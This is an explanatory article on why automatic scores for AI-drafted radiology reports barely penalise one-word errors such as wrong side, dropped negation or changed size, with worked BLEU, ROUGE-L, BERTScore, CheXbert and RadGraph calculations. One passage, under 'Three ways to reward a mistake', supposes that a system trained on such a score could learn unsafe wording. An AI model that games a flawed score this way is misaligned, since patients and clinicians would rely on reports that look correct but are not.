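# Why automatic scores for medical reports miss or reward dangerous wording mistakes

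## What does an automatic report score measure?

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of an X-ray, CT scan or other imaging study. The doctor who ordered the study relies on it when choosing treatment. Researchers now build AI systems that draft these reports from the images. Checking every draft by hand would take radiologists too much time, so developers mostly test these systems with automatic scores. A scoring program compares the generated text with a report a radiologist wrote about the same images and returns a number. With many of these programs, a one-word mistake that would change a patient's treatment can lower the score less than a harmless change of phrasing does.

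An invented chest X-ray report reads, "Large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space. One system might write, "Large left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." Another might write, "Substantial pleural fluid on the right. Pneumothorax is absent. The cardiac silhouette is not enlarged." A clinician would choose the second version because it describes the same patient, whereas the first could lead a doctor to plan a drain for the wrong side of the chest. A count of shared words would rank the first version higher, because it keeps nine of the ten original words and the second keeps four.

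### What a radiology report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that a report give details of the patient and the examination, followed by the relevant clinical information, a body and an impression. The body describes the findings, compares them with any earlier studies, and should answer any specific question the referring doctor asked. The impression gives the diagnosis or the likely possibilities, and suggests follow-up where appropriate. Automatic scoring often covers only the findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 systems on a public leaderboard for findings sections in September 2026, and nine on its counterpart for findings and impression together.

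Much of a findings section typically describes what is normal. Durugöl, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, split the reports of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, into separate findings. The training reports describe a normal trachea in 20,687 of 23,469 scans. They rule out a pleural effusion in 13,314 scans and report one in 2,797. The phrasing is also repetitive, with 59% of the sentences in the validation reports appearing word for word in at least 50 training reports. Chest X-ray reports are repetitive too. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) found duplicated findings text in 14,596 training reports (11.9% of the total) in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, and the most frequent duplicates describe normal chests.

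Radiologists write down what they did not find because it may be what the referring doctor wanted to know, for example "no pulmonary embolism" (no blood clot in the arteries of the lungs). Doctors call an absence that answers the clinical question a pertinent negative. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* that the reason for the examination influences which absences a chest X-ray report mentions.

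The proportion of normal statements also depends on house style, and they are not always the majority. *PadChest-GR* (2024), a chest X-ray dataset, has 7,037 positive findings and 3,422 negative ones, because most of its reports with any negative finding contain a single catch-all, typically equivalent to "no other significant findings". Even in MIMIC-CXR, radiologists leave out many normal findings. *SemEnrich* (2026) filled in missing normal findings there and added a normal heart size to 22.0% of the training reports.

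When reports list normal findings at length, the words that determine treatment make up a small share of the text. A system can then match much of a typical report by repeating routine sentences. A normal template can do the same. This is a fixed report that states only normal findings and is written without looking at the image.

### How a program scores a report

For each study in a test set, the system receives the images, often with the reason for the examination, and writes a candidate report. A scoring program compares the candidate with the clinician's report, called the reference report, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Developers average these numbers over all studies and use the averages to compare systems.

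The comparison does not use the images, so it has to treat the reference as correct, which is a problem when the reference is incomplete. *RadMatch* counts an abnormal finding as an error if the reference does not mention it, though Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the finding may be a real one that the radiologist left out.

The wording of the reference report also affects the score. Jeong and colleagues had a language model rewrite reference reports in other reporting styles, and asked radiologists whether each rewrite would lead a treating physician to different decisions. The radiologists said it would not in 98.8% of 480 pairs. Yet in one of those pairs, the same candidate report scored 0.833 against the original reference and 0 against a rewrite that condensed the normal findings into a summary. The score therefore measures agreement with one radiologist's text,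 and clinical correctness is only part of that agreement.

Scores fall into four broad families, which overlap somewhat:

- Word-matching scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, compare the words of the two reports or numerical representations of those words.
- Clinical-finding extractors, such as CheXbert and RadGraph, turn each report into labels or linked findings, which a program then compares.
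- Language model judges, such as GREEN (the score in the example above), use a language model to find the errors in the candidate.
- Scores with severity weights, such as the one introduced in *CRIMSON* (2026), make an error count for more when its clinical consequence is greater.

### One word, different treatment

A single-term substitution changes only one word or number in a report. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) consulted clinicians and clinical guidelines to list the aspects of a report that an evaluation should check. The examples below for absence, severity, size and change over time are slightly adapted from theirs; the others are invented.

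| What changes | Reference report | Candidate report | What a clinician might do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | No evidence of pneumothorax | Evidence of pneumothorax | Prepare to treat a collapsed lung that the patient does not have |
| Laterality (side of the body) | Large right pleural effusion | Large left pleural effusion | Plan to drain the wrong side |
| Location | Nodule in the right upper lobe | Nodule in the right lower lobe | Aim a biopsy at the wrong part of the lung |
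| Severity | Heart is mildly enlarged | Heart is severely enlarged | Look urgently for heart failure instead of arranging routine follow-up |
| Size | 3-cm mass | 8-cm mass | Assign a higher cancer stage and reconsider surgery |
| Change since a prior study | Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) has improved | Pulmonary edema has worsened | Step up a treatment that is already working |
| Certainty | Possible pneumonia | Definite pneumonia | Start antibiotics and stop looking for other causes |

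The opposite error, changing "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax", can be worse because nobody then calls the treating doctor about it. The American College of Radiology lists pneumothorax among the findings that may warrant contacting that doctor immediately instead of waiting for the report to arrive through the usual channels.

Human authors make these mistakes too. For *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist checked 10,000 X-ray reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and found a side error in 120 of them (1.20%). The rate was 0.57% among reports on a single examination. Both figures cover only examinations where the order named a side, and only errors that were clear from the order and the report, because nobody rechecked the images. The paper cites earlier cases in which side errors led surgeons to remove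 a patient's only functioning kidney or to amputate on the wrong side.

Drafts need such corrections far more often. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (2020), Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues tracked what senior radiologists in Basel changed in 78,625 reports drafted by trainees. The radiologists most often changed the words "right", "left", "one" and "none", each about once every 9 to 14 reports. The reports were in German, where "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, and Vosshenrich and colleagues blame speech recognition for confusing them. Some of the edits may have been rephrasing, so the counts are not error rates.

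Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, found that 4.6% of 95,582 Chinese reports still contained an error visible from the text alone after senior radiologists had reviewed them. The error categories include confusing left with right, confusing millimetres with centimetres, misspellings, and conclusions that do not match the findings. The reference report used for scoring is therefore occasionally wrong, and when it names the wrong side, a candidate report that names the correct side loses points.

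### Which errors matter

An error is clinically significant if it could change a patient's treatment or follow-up, and insignificant otherwise. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) adds a "critical" level for reports that contradict themselves badly enough to destroy a reader's trust.

The same kind of substitution can be dangerous or harmless, and Li and colleagues pair examples of each. Changing a 3-cm mass to an 8-cm mass is a significant error, but placing the tip of a breathing tube within 0.9 cm of the fork of the windpipe is not, when the reference report says within 1 cm.

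How serious an error is also depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. Corbière and colleagues put omitting or reversing "no pulmonary embolism" in the highest of their four tiers when the CT scan was ordered to look for a clot in the lungs. They put errors about an absence that answers no clinical question in the lowest tier. A program that compares two findings sections without knowing the reason for the scan cannot make that distinction.

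Significant errors are also hard to produce on demand. Corbière and colleagues had a language model write 300 candidate CT reports, each with up to seven inserted errors that were meant to be significant. Two radiologists read each candidate without knowing what the model had inserted. Across the 600 readings, they logged 1,582 errors and judged only 29% of them significant. Experiments that insert errors into reports therefore need clinicians to confirm that those errors would matter.

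### Discrimination and robustness

A useful score must mark down or flag clinically significant errors (discrimination) without penalising harmless rewording (robustness). *CTest-Metric* (2026) likewise requires scores for CT reports to be unaffected by writing style and to respond to subtle but critical factual mismatches.

Li and colleagues measure discrimination and robustness with two average scores. The average for candidates that each contain a significant error should be low, and the average for candidates with harmless differences should be high. Neither average means much alone. A program that gave every candidate the maximum score would be perfectly robust but would not discriminate at all. One that gave zero to any text not identical to the reference would catch every dangerous change but would also mark down every harmless one. The gap between the averages is more informative,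 although a large gap can still hide particular kinds of error, such as swapped sides, that score higher than harmless differences.

### Three ways to reward a mistake

A score can "reward" a dangerous mistake in three senses, and each calls for different evidence.

The mildest failure is that the flawed report still scores near the maximum. Researchers can test this by changing one word in a reference report and scoring the result against the original. A correct report may still score higher, so the two reports aren't necessarily ranked in the wrong order, but the penalty for the mistake is small. In an average over thousands of studies, a system that sometimes confuses left and right loses few points, and it can regain them by phrasing its normal findings the way the references do.

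It is worse if the flawed report scores above a harmless rewording of the same reference, as happened with the word count in the opening example. Showing this requires comparing two candidates, and the result depends on how heavily the harmless one is reworded. If the second system had only replaced "Large" with "Sizeable", it too would have kept nine of the ten words, and the two reports would have tied. In some ways a tie is more informative, because the two edits are equally small and only one of them endangers the patient.

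The most serious possibility is that a system trained to raise its score learns to make such mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that a score that misses what clinicians value may encourage unsafe output. But neither a near-maximum score nor a reversed pair proves that this happens. If a score barely changes between "left" and "right", a system has little reason to get the side right, but that doesn't give it a reason to get the side wrong. To find out whether a system learns to make mistakes or only fails to learn to avoid them, researchers have to train it on the score and count the errors in its reports.

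## Why do word-matching scores barely react to one changed word?

Word-matching scores average over all the words in a report, so changing one word has little effect. BLEU and METEOR, which come from machine translation, and ROUGE-L, which comes from text summarisation, count the words or word sequences that two texts share. Early studies of report generation relied on BLEU and ROUGE (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RadEval*). BERTScore (2019) instead compares numerical representations of the words, so it gives a smaller penalty for rewording, but also for writing "left" in place of "right".

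### How BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR work

BLEU uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Right pleural effusion" is a 3-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, the program calculates a precision pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word earns nothing. BLEU-4, the usual version, multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

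BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Without the brevity penalty (BP), a candidate consisting only of "No pneumothorax is seen" would get full marks whenever the reference contained that sentence. BP is exp(1 − r/c) when the candidate's word count, c, is less than the reference's, r, and 1 otherwise.

Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed ROUGE-L in 2004 for judging summaries. It depends on the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. If that series has L words, the reference m words and the candidate k words, then recall R is L/m, precision P is L/k, and

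ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

A large β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, the formula reduces to 2L/(m + k), which is used below.

Lin designed ROUGE-L to take word order into account. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", it gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5. This makes sense when the risk is a scrambled sentence. But a report that puts fluid on the wrong side of the chest still has its words in the expected order, so checking word order doesn't catch the mistake.

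METEOR (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) makes some allowance for rewording by matching words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms in a dictionary. It combines precision and recall, with most of the weight on recall, and then cuts the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered rather than in unbroken runs.

Suppose the reference report is "There is a large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen." The table gives the scores of four candidates, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

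| Candidate report | Clinical meaning | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Wrong side | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| There is a large right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is seen. | Invented pneumothorax | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| There is a sizeable right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
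| Sizeable pleural effusion on the right. Pneumothorax absent. | Unchanged | 0 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

When the sentence names the wrong side, 10 of its 11 single words still match the reference, as do 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.242, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is 0.70. The longest common subsequence has 10 words, so ROUGE-L is 20/22, or 0.91. Replacing "large" with "sizeable" breaks the same number of n-grams and lowers both scores by the same amount. Deleting "no" lowers ROUGE-L even less, because every remaining word is in the reference and in order.

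The full rewrite shares only four of its eight words with the reference, one of its seven pairs of adjacent words, and no longer sequence. The METEOR scores in the table are based on the assumption that METEOR's dictionary does not pair "large" with "sizeable". If it did, the one-word rewording would score almost 1, but the full rewrite would rise only to about 0.35.

The rewrite's BLEU score is zero partly because BLEU is scoring one short report. BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever any of its components is zero, and NLTK, a Python library for language processing, returns 0 in that case. Banerjee and Lavie pointed out that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless for this reason, and that BLEU was meant for counts pooled over a whole test set. One common correction adds 1 to the matches and totals for word pairs and longer runs. This raises the rewrite's score to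 about 0.16, still well below the wrong-side report's 0.73. Pooling doesn't reverse the order either, because the rewrite adds 21 unmatched n-grams to the pool and the wrong-side report adds 10.

### Longer reports hide the error better

The arithmetic generalises easily. A report of N words contains N − n + 1 n-grams. A word with at least three others on each side of it belongs to one single-word n-gram, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four. If no n-gram occurs twice and the new word creates no accidental match, changing that word gives

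pₙ = 1 − n/(N − n + 1)

The candidate keeps its length, so the brevity penalty stays at 1. ROUGE-L is 1 − 1/N.

| Words in the report | BLEU-4 after one change | ROUGE-L after one change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 120 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Changing one word in a long report of N words lowers BLEU-4 by about 2.5/N, where 2.5 is the average of the phrase lengths it compares (1, 2, 3 and 4 words). The loss depends only on the report's length and, if the word is near the start or end, on its position. In a 60-word report, replacing two adjectives that are well apart with harmless synonyms lowers BLEU-4 from 1 to 0.91, about twice the loss from naming the wrong lung.

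Real reports repeat phrases, which can make these scores even less sensitive to an error. If a reference describes a large right effusion and a small left one, a candidate that swaps the two sides still matches every word.

Translation researchers could accept this because they mostly wanted to compare systems. On a set of Chinese-to-English translations, Banerjee and Lavie found that systems' average METEOR scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331. Each sentence also had four human translations to match against, whereas a radiology report usually has one reference.

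Averaging over a test set also distorts scores because frequent words dominate the total. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) tested this on image captions by removing one word wherever it appeared. Removing every "a" cut BLEU by 53.8%, METEOR by 17.9% and BERTScore by 12.9%. BLEU fell less when every "people" was removed, although losing that word makes a caption far less useful.

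### How BERTScore gives partial credit

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted to stop scores from punishing paraphrases. Their example has the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matching with four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT, trained largely by predicting words hidden from a text, converts each word or piece of a word (a token) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "right" has a different one in "right lung" than in "all right".
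2. The program calculates the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. Each token takes the most similar token in the other report as its partner, even if another token already has that partner.
4. The average of these best similarities over the reference tokens is the recall, and the average over the candidate tokens is the precision. BERTScore usually means their harmonic mean, F.

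For a reference with m tokens x and a candidate with k tokens y, the formulas are

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR/(P + R)

The averaging in the last step dilutes an error just as ROUGE-L does, and the cosine dilutes it again. If "left" and "right" have a similarity of s and every other token matches perfectly, the score is 1 − (1 − s)/N. With illustrative values of s = 0.9 and N = 60, naming the wrong side lowers the score by less than 0.002, a tenth of the drop in ROUGE-L. In practice the neighbouring vectors also shift a little, which lowers the score further, but the matching rule in step 3 can offset some of the loss. If the candidate contains "left pleural effusion" and later "the right lung is clear", the reference's "right" can pair with that later "right".

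Raw BERTScores tend to fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b were 0.8, a loss of 0.002 would become 0.01. Losses from harmless rewording would also grow fivefold, so candidates would keep the same ranking.

Automatic scores can fail to penalize a wrong number at all. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging substitutions that BERTScore misses, and found that changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" in one example raised the score by 0.28%. Such a search shows that these cases exist, but not how common they are.

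### Why opposite statements get similar vectors

A model that learns by filling in hidden words learns little that separates "left" from "right", because both fit the gap in "large ___ pleural effusion" and appear among much the same words throughout a collection of reports. "Mild" and "severe" also share most of their surrounding words. Negation differs slightly because "no" and "large" do not often fit the same gap, but "no pleural effusion" and "pleural effusion" still have the same topic and nearly the same words.

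Most of the recent evidence concerns a simpler comparison than BERTScore, in which a single vector represents each whole text. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested nine models on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters had given a paraphrase of it 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of the models still scored the headline as more similar to its negation than to the paraphrase (0.94 against 0.82 for one of them), and the ninth scored the two equally.

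The result was less one-sided over a larger set of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the models ranked the paraphrase above the negation in 77% of cases. For looser paraphrases, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the models ranked the negation higher slightly more than half the time.

Chest X-ray reports show the same pattern. Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, compared the text "Mild cardiomegaly. The lungs are clear." with several others (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart):

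| Compared text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Severe cardiomegaly. The lungs are clear. | 0.998 |
| The cardiomediastinal silhouette is normal. The lungs are clear. | 0.768 |
| The cardiac silhouette is moderately enlarged. No pleural effusion. | 0.692 |

The text that describes a normal heart scores higher than the one that describes a moderately enlarged heart, probably because the higher-scoring text repeats "the lungs are clear". Changing "mild" to "severe" barely changes the score.

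Sentence length also matters. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence of more than 40 words about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to the same sentence with "very well" added. Negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

Evidence suggests that these models do register the word "no". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how far adding "not" moves a phrase's vector in a model that represents text and images together. The shift was 31% of the vector's length and went in a broadly consistent direction whatever the phrase described. Of the four negative wordings tested, "not a" gave the strongest signal and "no", the standard word in radiology reports, the weakest. The information is in the vector, but a single similarity score obscures it because the two phrases share so much else. Cao improved the handling of negation without retraining any model,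 by giving more weight to the parts of the vector that best separate paraphrases from negations.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates the size of an edit from its meaning. Reversed instructions typically shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary with the original, while faithful restatements shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the text's vector less than the restatement did. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with equal amounts of shared wording, the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The test sets were small, with ten pairs in each condition, but they suggest that the encoders respond to a reversal when the amount of rewording is held constant. Report scoring doesn't hold it constant, since a dangerous candidate report often differs from the reference by one word, while a harmless one may have been written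 from scratch.

The scores did even worse with changed quantities and units than with negations. Frias also measured how often a faithful rewrite scored above an altered instruction, where 50% would be chance. The faithful rewrite scored higher 43% to 44% of the time when the alteration was a negation, but only 7% to 16% of the time when it was a changed quantity or unit. An edit from 3 cm to 8 cm may therefore be harder to catch than a missing "no".

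### Rare-word weights, medical encoders and negation training

One possible fix is to give important words more weight. BERTScore can weight each token by its inverse document frequency, −log(share of reference reports that contain it), and CIDEr, an image-captioning score, weights n-grams similarly. In Zhang and colleagues' translation tests, BERTScore's weighting barely changed agreement with human ratings for six of seven language pairs.

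Giving rarer words more weight could do harm in radiology, because "no", the most dangerous word to lose, is one of the most common. Ko and Park list the five most frequent reports in their MIMIC training data, and all five begin with "No". If 95% of reports contain "no", its weight is 0.05. A word found in 1% of reports has a weight of 4.6, about 90 times as much. Deleting "no" would then barely change the score, while deleting an unusual but harmless word such as "sizeable" would change it much more. "Left" and "right" are also common, so they would get low weights too.

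Another option is to replace the general language model with one trained on medical text, which should be better at recognizing that terms such as "cardiomegaly" and "enlarged cardiac silhouette" are close in meaning. Xu and colleagues trained an encoder on chest X-ray reports from three public collections and used it to calculate BERTScore. They then compared the scores of 624 candidate reports with the number of clinically significant errors that radiologists had marked in them, using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. A good score should fall as errors increase, so values near −1 are best. Ordinary BERTScore had a tau of −0.027, which was indistinguishable from no relationship, and the radiology version reached −0.076.

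That improvement is very small, and it did not hold in every comparison. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates written for the same study, ordinary BERTScore reached −0.160 and ranked among the three best scores, while the radiology version did not. Their encoder also clearly beat general models at finding similar reports. But that test treated two reports as similar if they shared a label such as "pleural effusion", with no side given, so it could not show whether the encoder tells left from right.

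Medical models that match text with images also have trouble with negation. *NAST* (2026) tested seven of them on multiple-choice questions written in affirmative and negated forms with the same clinical meaning, and all seven did worse on the negated form. Sheshappanavar (2025), in *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging*, describes a similar weakness in CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and attributes it to the overlap in wording between "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion".

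Training directly on negation works better for detecting negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trained a sentence encoder on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, some negated and some harmlessly paraphrased. On a benchmark of translations with deliberate errors, the score drop grew from 0.14 to 0.65 for a negated sentence and from 0.07 to 0.24 for an antonym, but only from 0.01 to 0.02 for a replaced number. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) extends this training to hedged statements, which could help separate "possible pneumonia" from "definite pneumonia". Each type of error seems to need its own training examples, including confusion of left and right and wrong measurements.

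Rarity weights and medical encoders also lack any information about treatment, and more data would not change that. A word's weight depends on how many reports include it, and its vector depends on the words it usually appears with. "Left" gets the same rarity weight in "left pneumothorax" as in "frontal and left lateral views", where it only describes how the patient stood for the X-ray, but only an error about the pneumothorax could lead a doctor to put a chest tube into the wrong side.

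## What do clinical-finding extractors miss?

Clinical-finding extractors turn each report into a set of findings before comparing them, so much harmless rewording doesn't affect the score. They can still fail in two ways. In an extraction failure, the extractor records findings incorrectly, for example by including one that the report rules out. In a comparison failure, the extractor records the findings correctly, but the comparison ignores the detail that changed or gives it little weight. A more accurate extractor fixes only extraction failures.

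### CheXbert's 14 labels

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to fill in the same 14-entry checklist for every chest X-ray report. Twelve entries are kinds of abnormality, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion and fracture. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The model marks each of the first 13 as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned). "No Finding" can only be positive or blank.

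A scoring program runs CheXbert on both reports and compares the checklists, usually with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision and recall count shared positive findings instead of shared words. Xu and colleagues describe the comparison as covering only presence and absence, so a finding that the report rules out counts the same as one it never mentions. A candidate that omits "no pneumothorax" loses no points, even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to look for one.

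In the earlier example, "There is a large right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen," CheXbert should mark pleural effusion positive, pneumothorax negative and everything else blank. Deleting "No" changes pneumothorax to positive and lowers the score. Writing "left" for "right", or "small" for "large", changes none of the 14 labels. The labels also don't distinguish a mildly enlarged heart from a severely enlarged one, a 3-cm mass from an 8-cm mass, or edema that has improved from edema that has worsened. These are comparison failures, and more accurate labeling would not fix them because the checklist has nowhere to record the differences.

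A score can miss even the negation error if it leaves out the finding involved. Some studies score all 14 entries and others only five, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. The five are atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is not among them, so a candidate report that invents one can still get full marks on the short version. The choice also changes the results. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 of 62.2% for one system on the five findings and 56.0% on the full list.

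Xu and colleagues also describe SRR-BERT, which has 55 labels. A longer list covers more diseases, but it still can't detect a left-right swap unless each side has its own label.

CheXbert vector similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CheXbert produces for the two reports, and it doesn't use the model's labels. Changing a finding's side from left to right could change these vectors slightly. But Smit and colleagues trained the model to predict labels that don't depend on side, so keeping that information would have done little to improve its predictions.

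### How RadGraph F1 works

Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, wanted to capture details that a fixed list leaves out. Radiologists annotated 500 chest X-ray reports, and Jain and colleagues trained a model to annotate new ones in the same way. The annotations have two parts:

- An entity is a word or short phrase with one of four labels: anatomy, observation definitely present, observation uncertain, or observation definitely absent.
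- A relation is a link from one entity to another. It shows that the first modifies the second, is located at it, or suggests it.

Descriptive words are entities too, and they take the type of the word they modify. In an example that Delbrouck and colleagues work through, "right" is an anatomy entity that modifies "lobe", "increased" is an observation that modifies "opacity", and an absent "pneumothorax" has no links. By the same rules, the example report contains five entities and three relations:

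- "Large" and "effusion" are observations that are present, "right" and "pleural" are anatomy, and "pneumothorax" is an observation that is absent.
- "Large" modifies "effusion", "right" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural".

"No" is not an entity, and its meaning is recorded only in the "absent" label on "pneumothorax".

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* sets out the matching rule for RadGraph F1. Two entities match if they have the same text and the same label. Two relations match if they have the same type and both of their entities match. The program calculates F1 separately for entities and relations and takes the average:

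RadGraph F1 = (entity F1 + relation F1) / 2

When the candidate names the wrong side, "left" does not match "right", so four of the five entities match. The relation from "right" to "pleural" does not match either, so two of the three relations match. The score is (0.80 + 0.67)/2, or 0.73.

Deleting "No" changes the label on "pneumothorax" from absent to present, so again four of five entities match. The three relations don't involve "pneumothorax", so they all still match. The score is (0.80 + 1)/2, or 0.90.

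The table also includes three harmless rewordings. It assumes that both extractors read every sentence correctly, and the CheXbert columns are calculated as if the report were the entire test set.

| Candidate report | Clinical meaning | CheXbert F1, 14 labels | CheXbert F1, 5 labels | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Wrong side | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
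| There is a large right pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is seen. | Invented pneumothorax | 0.67 | 1 | 0.90 |
| There is a sizeable right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax is seen. | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| There is large right pleural fluid. No pneumothorax is seen. | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Sizeable pleural effusion on the right. Pneumothorax absent. | Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 0.57 or 0.73 |

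The last row depends on whether the extractor links "right" to "effusion" or to "pleural". Either way, the full rewrite scores much higher than the 0.32 it got under ROUGE-L.

Even so, RadGraph F1 scores the version with the invented pneumothorax higher than every harmless version. It penalizes a changed word more when that word has more relations to other words. "Effusion" has two relations, so replacing it with "fluid" lowers the score more than either dangerous error does. "Pneumothorax" has none, and many pertinent negatives, such as "No pneumothorax" and "No edema", share this structure.

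Delbrouck and colleagues define three other versions. One compares only entities, another also checks whether each entity has an outgoing link, and the strictest checks where that link leads. All three give 0.80 to the wrong side, the invented pneumothorax and the harmless change to "sizeable". They no longer penalize negation errors less than other errors, but they still penalize dangerous changes no more than harmless ones.

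### Every entity counts the same

RadGraph F1 has no information about which entities affect treatment, so a long report dilutes a fatal mismatch just as it dilutes a changed word. The 500 reports that Jain and colleagues used to develop RadGraph contain 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations, or about 29 and 22 per report. In an average report, with no repeated entities, a wrong side that breaks one link lowers the score by

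½ × (1/29 + 1/22) ≈ 0.04

An invented pneumothorax lowers it by ½ × 1/29, or about 0.017.

The relevant sections of these reports average 62 words. At that length, a perfectly accurate RadGraph extractor would penalise the wrong-side error about as much as BLEU-4 does (0.04), and the invented pneumothorax about as much as ROUGE-L does (0.016). It mainly adds tolerance of changes in word order and filler words.

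The links do not always reveal swapped sides either. Suppose the reference report is "Large right pleural effusion. Small left pleural effusion", and the candidate swaps "right" and "left". Both reports contain the same entities, and in both, "large" and "small" modify "effusion", "right" and "left" modify "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural", so RadGraph F1 is 1. The extractor has recorded which effusion is large, but the comparison checks one link at a time and matches entities by their text, so it doesn't distinguish the two effusions.

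In the radiologists' error counts that Xu and colleagues collected, CheXbert's scores tracked the number of omitted findings. But even the three best-ranked scores showed no significant relationship with the number of findings given the wrong location or severity.

### When the extractor misreads the report

Extraction errors add to these problems. Jain and colleagues tested their model on 50 reports from each of two hospitals' collections. Two radiologists independently annotated every report. The table gives F1 for each type of observation, counting an entity as correct only if its boundaries and label are right. The radiologist columns compare the two radiologists with each other.

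| Observation label | Model, MIMIC-CXR | Radiologists, MIMIC-CXR | Model, CheXpert | Radiologists, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely present | 0.922 | 0.981 | 0.884 | 0.917 |
| Definitely absent | 0.952 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Uncertain | 0.700 | 0.953 | 0.714 | 0.757 |

The model handles negation well, so when a missing "no" barely changes RadGraph F1, the cause is usually the comparison step. Uncertainty is much harder for the model. Only 4.7% of the entities in the training data were uncertain, and people also disagree about hedged wording (the radiologists scored 0.757 on the CheXpert reports). In one case, a radiologist labelled "with suggestion of osteopenia" (low bone density) as definitely present, while the model labelled it uncertain. The model may therefore miss a change from "possible pneumonia" to "definite pneumonia".

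The model also extracts relations, which make up half of RadGraph F1, less reliably than entities. Its overall F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.823 for relations and 0.940 for entities.

Smit and colleagues report a combined F1 for CheXbert that covers positive, negative and uncertain labels. It averaged 0.798 on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, compared with 0.805 for a radiologist. It was 0.928 for pneumothorax but 0.664 for lung lesions, the label that covers masses and nodules. CheXbert got nine more negative labels right than the radiologist, and three fewer uncertain ones. A single radiologist supplied the correct answers, so differences this small mean little.

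A labeller that misreads a report can miss a dangerous change to its wording. The CheXpert labeller, CheXbert's rule-based predecessor, marked fracture as positive in a report containing "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". If a candidate report dropped that "no", the labeller would presumably mark fracture as positive in both reports, so comparing the fracture labels would not reveal the error.

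Extractors can also be less accurate on unfamiliar reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a new labeller, built because CheXbert's performance varied on the study's dataset.

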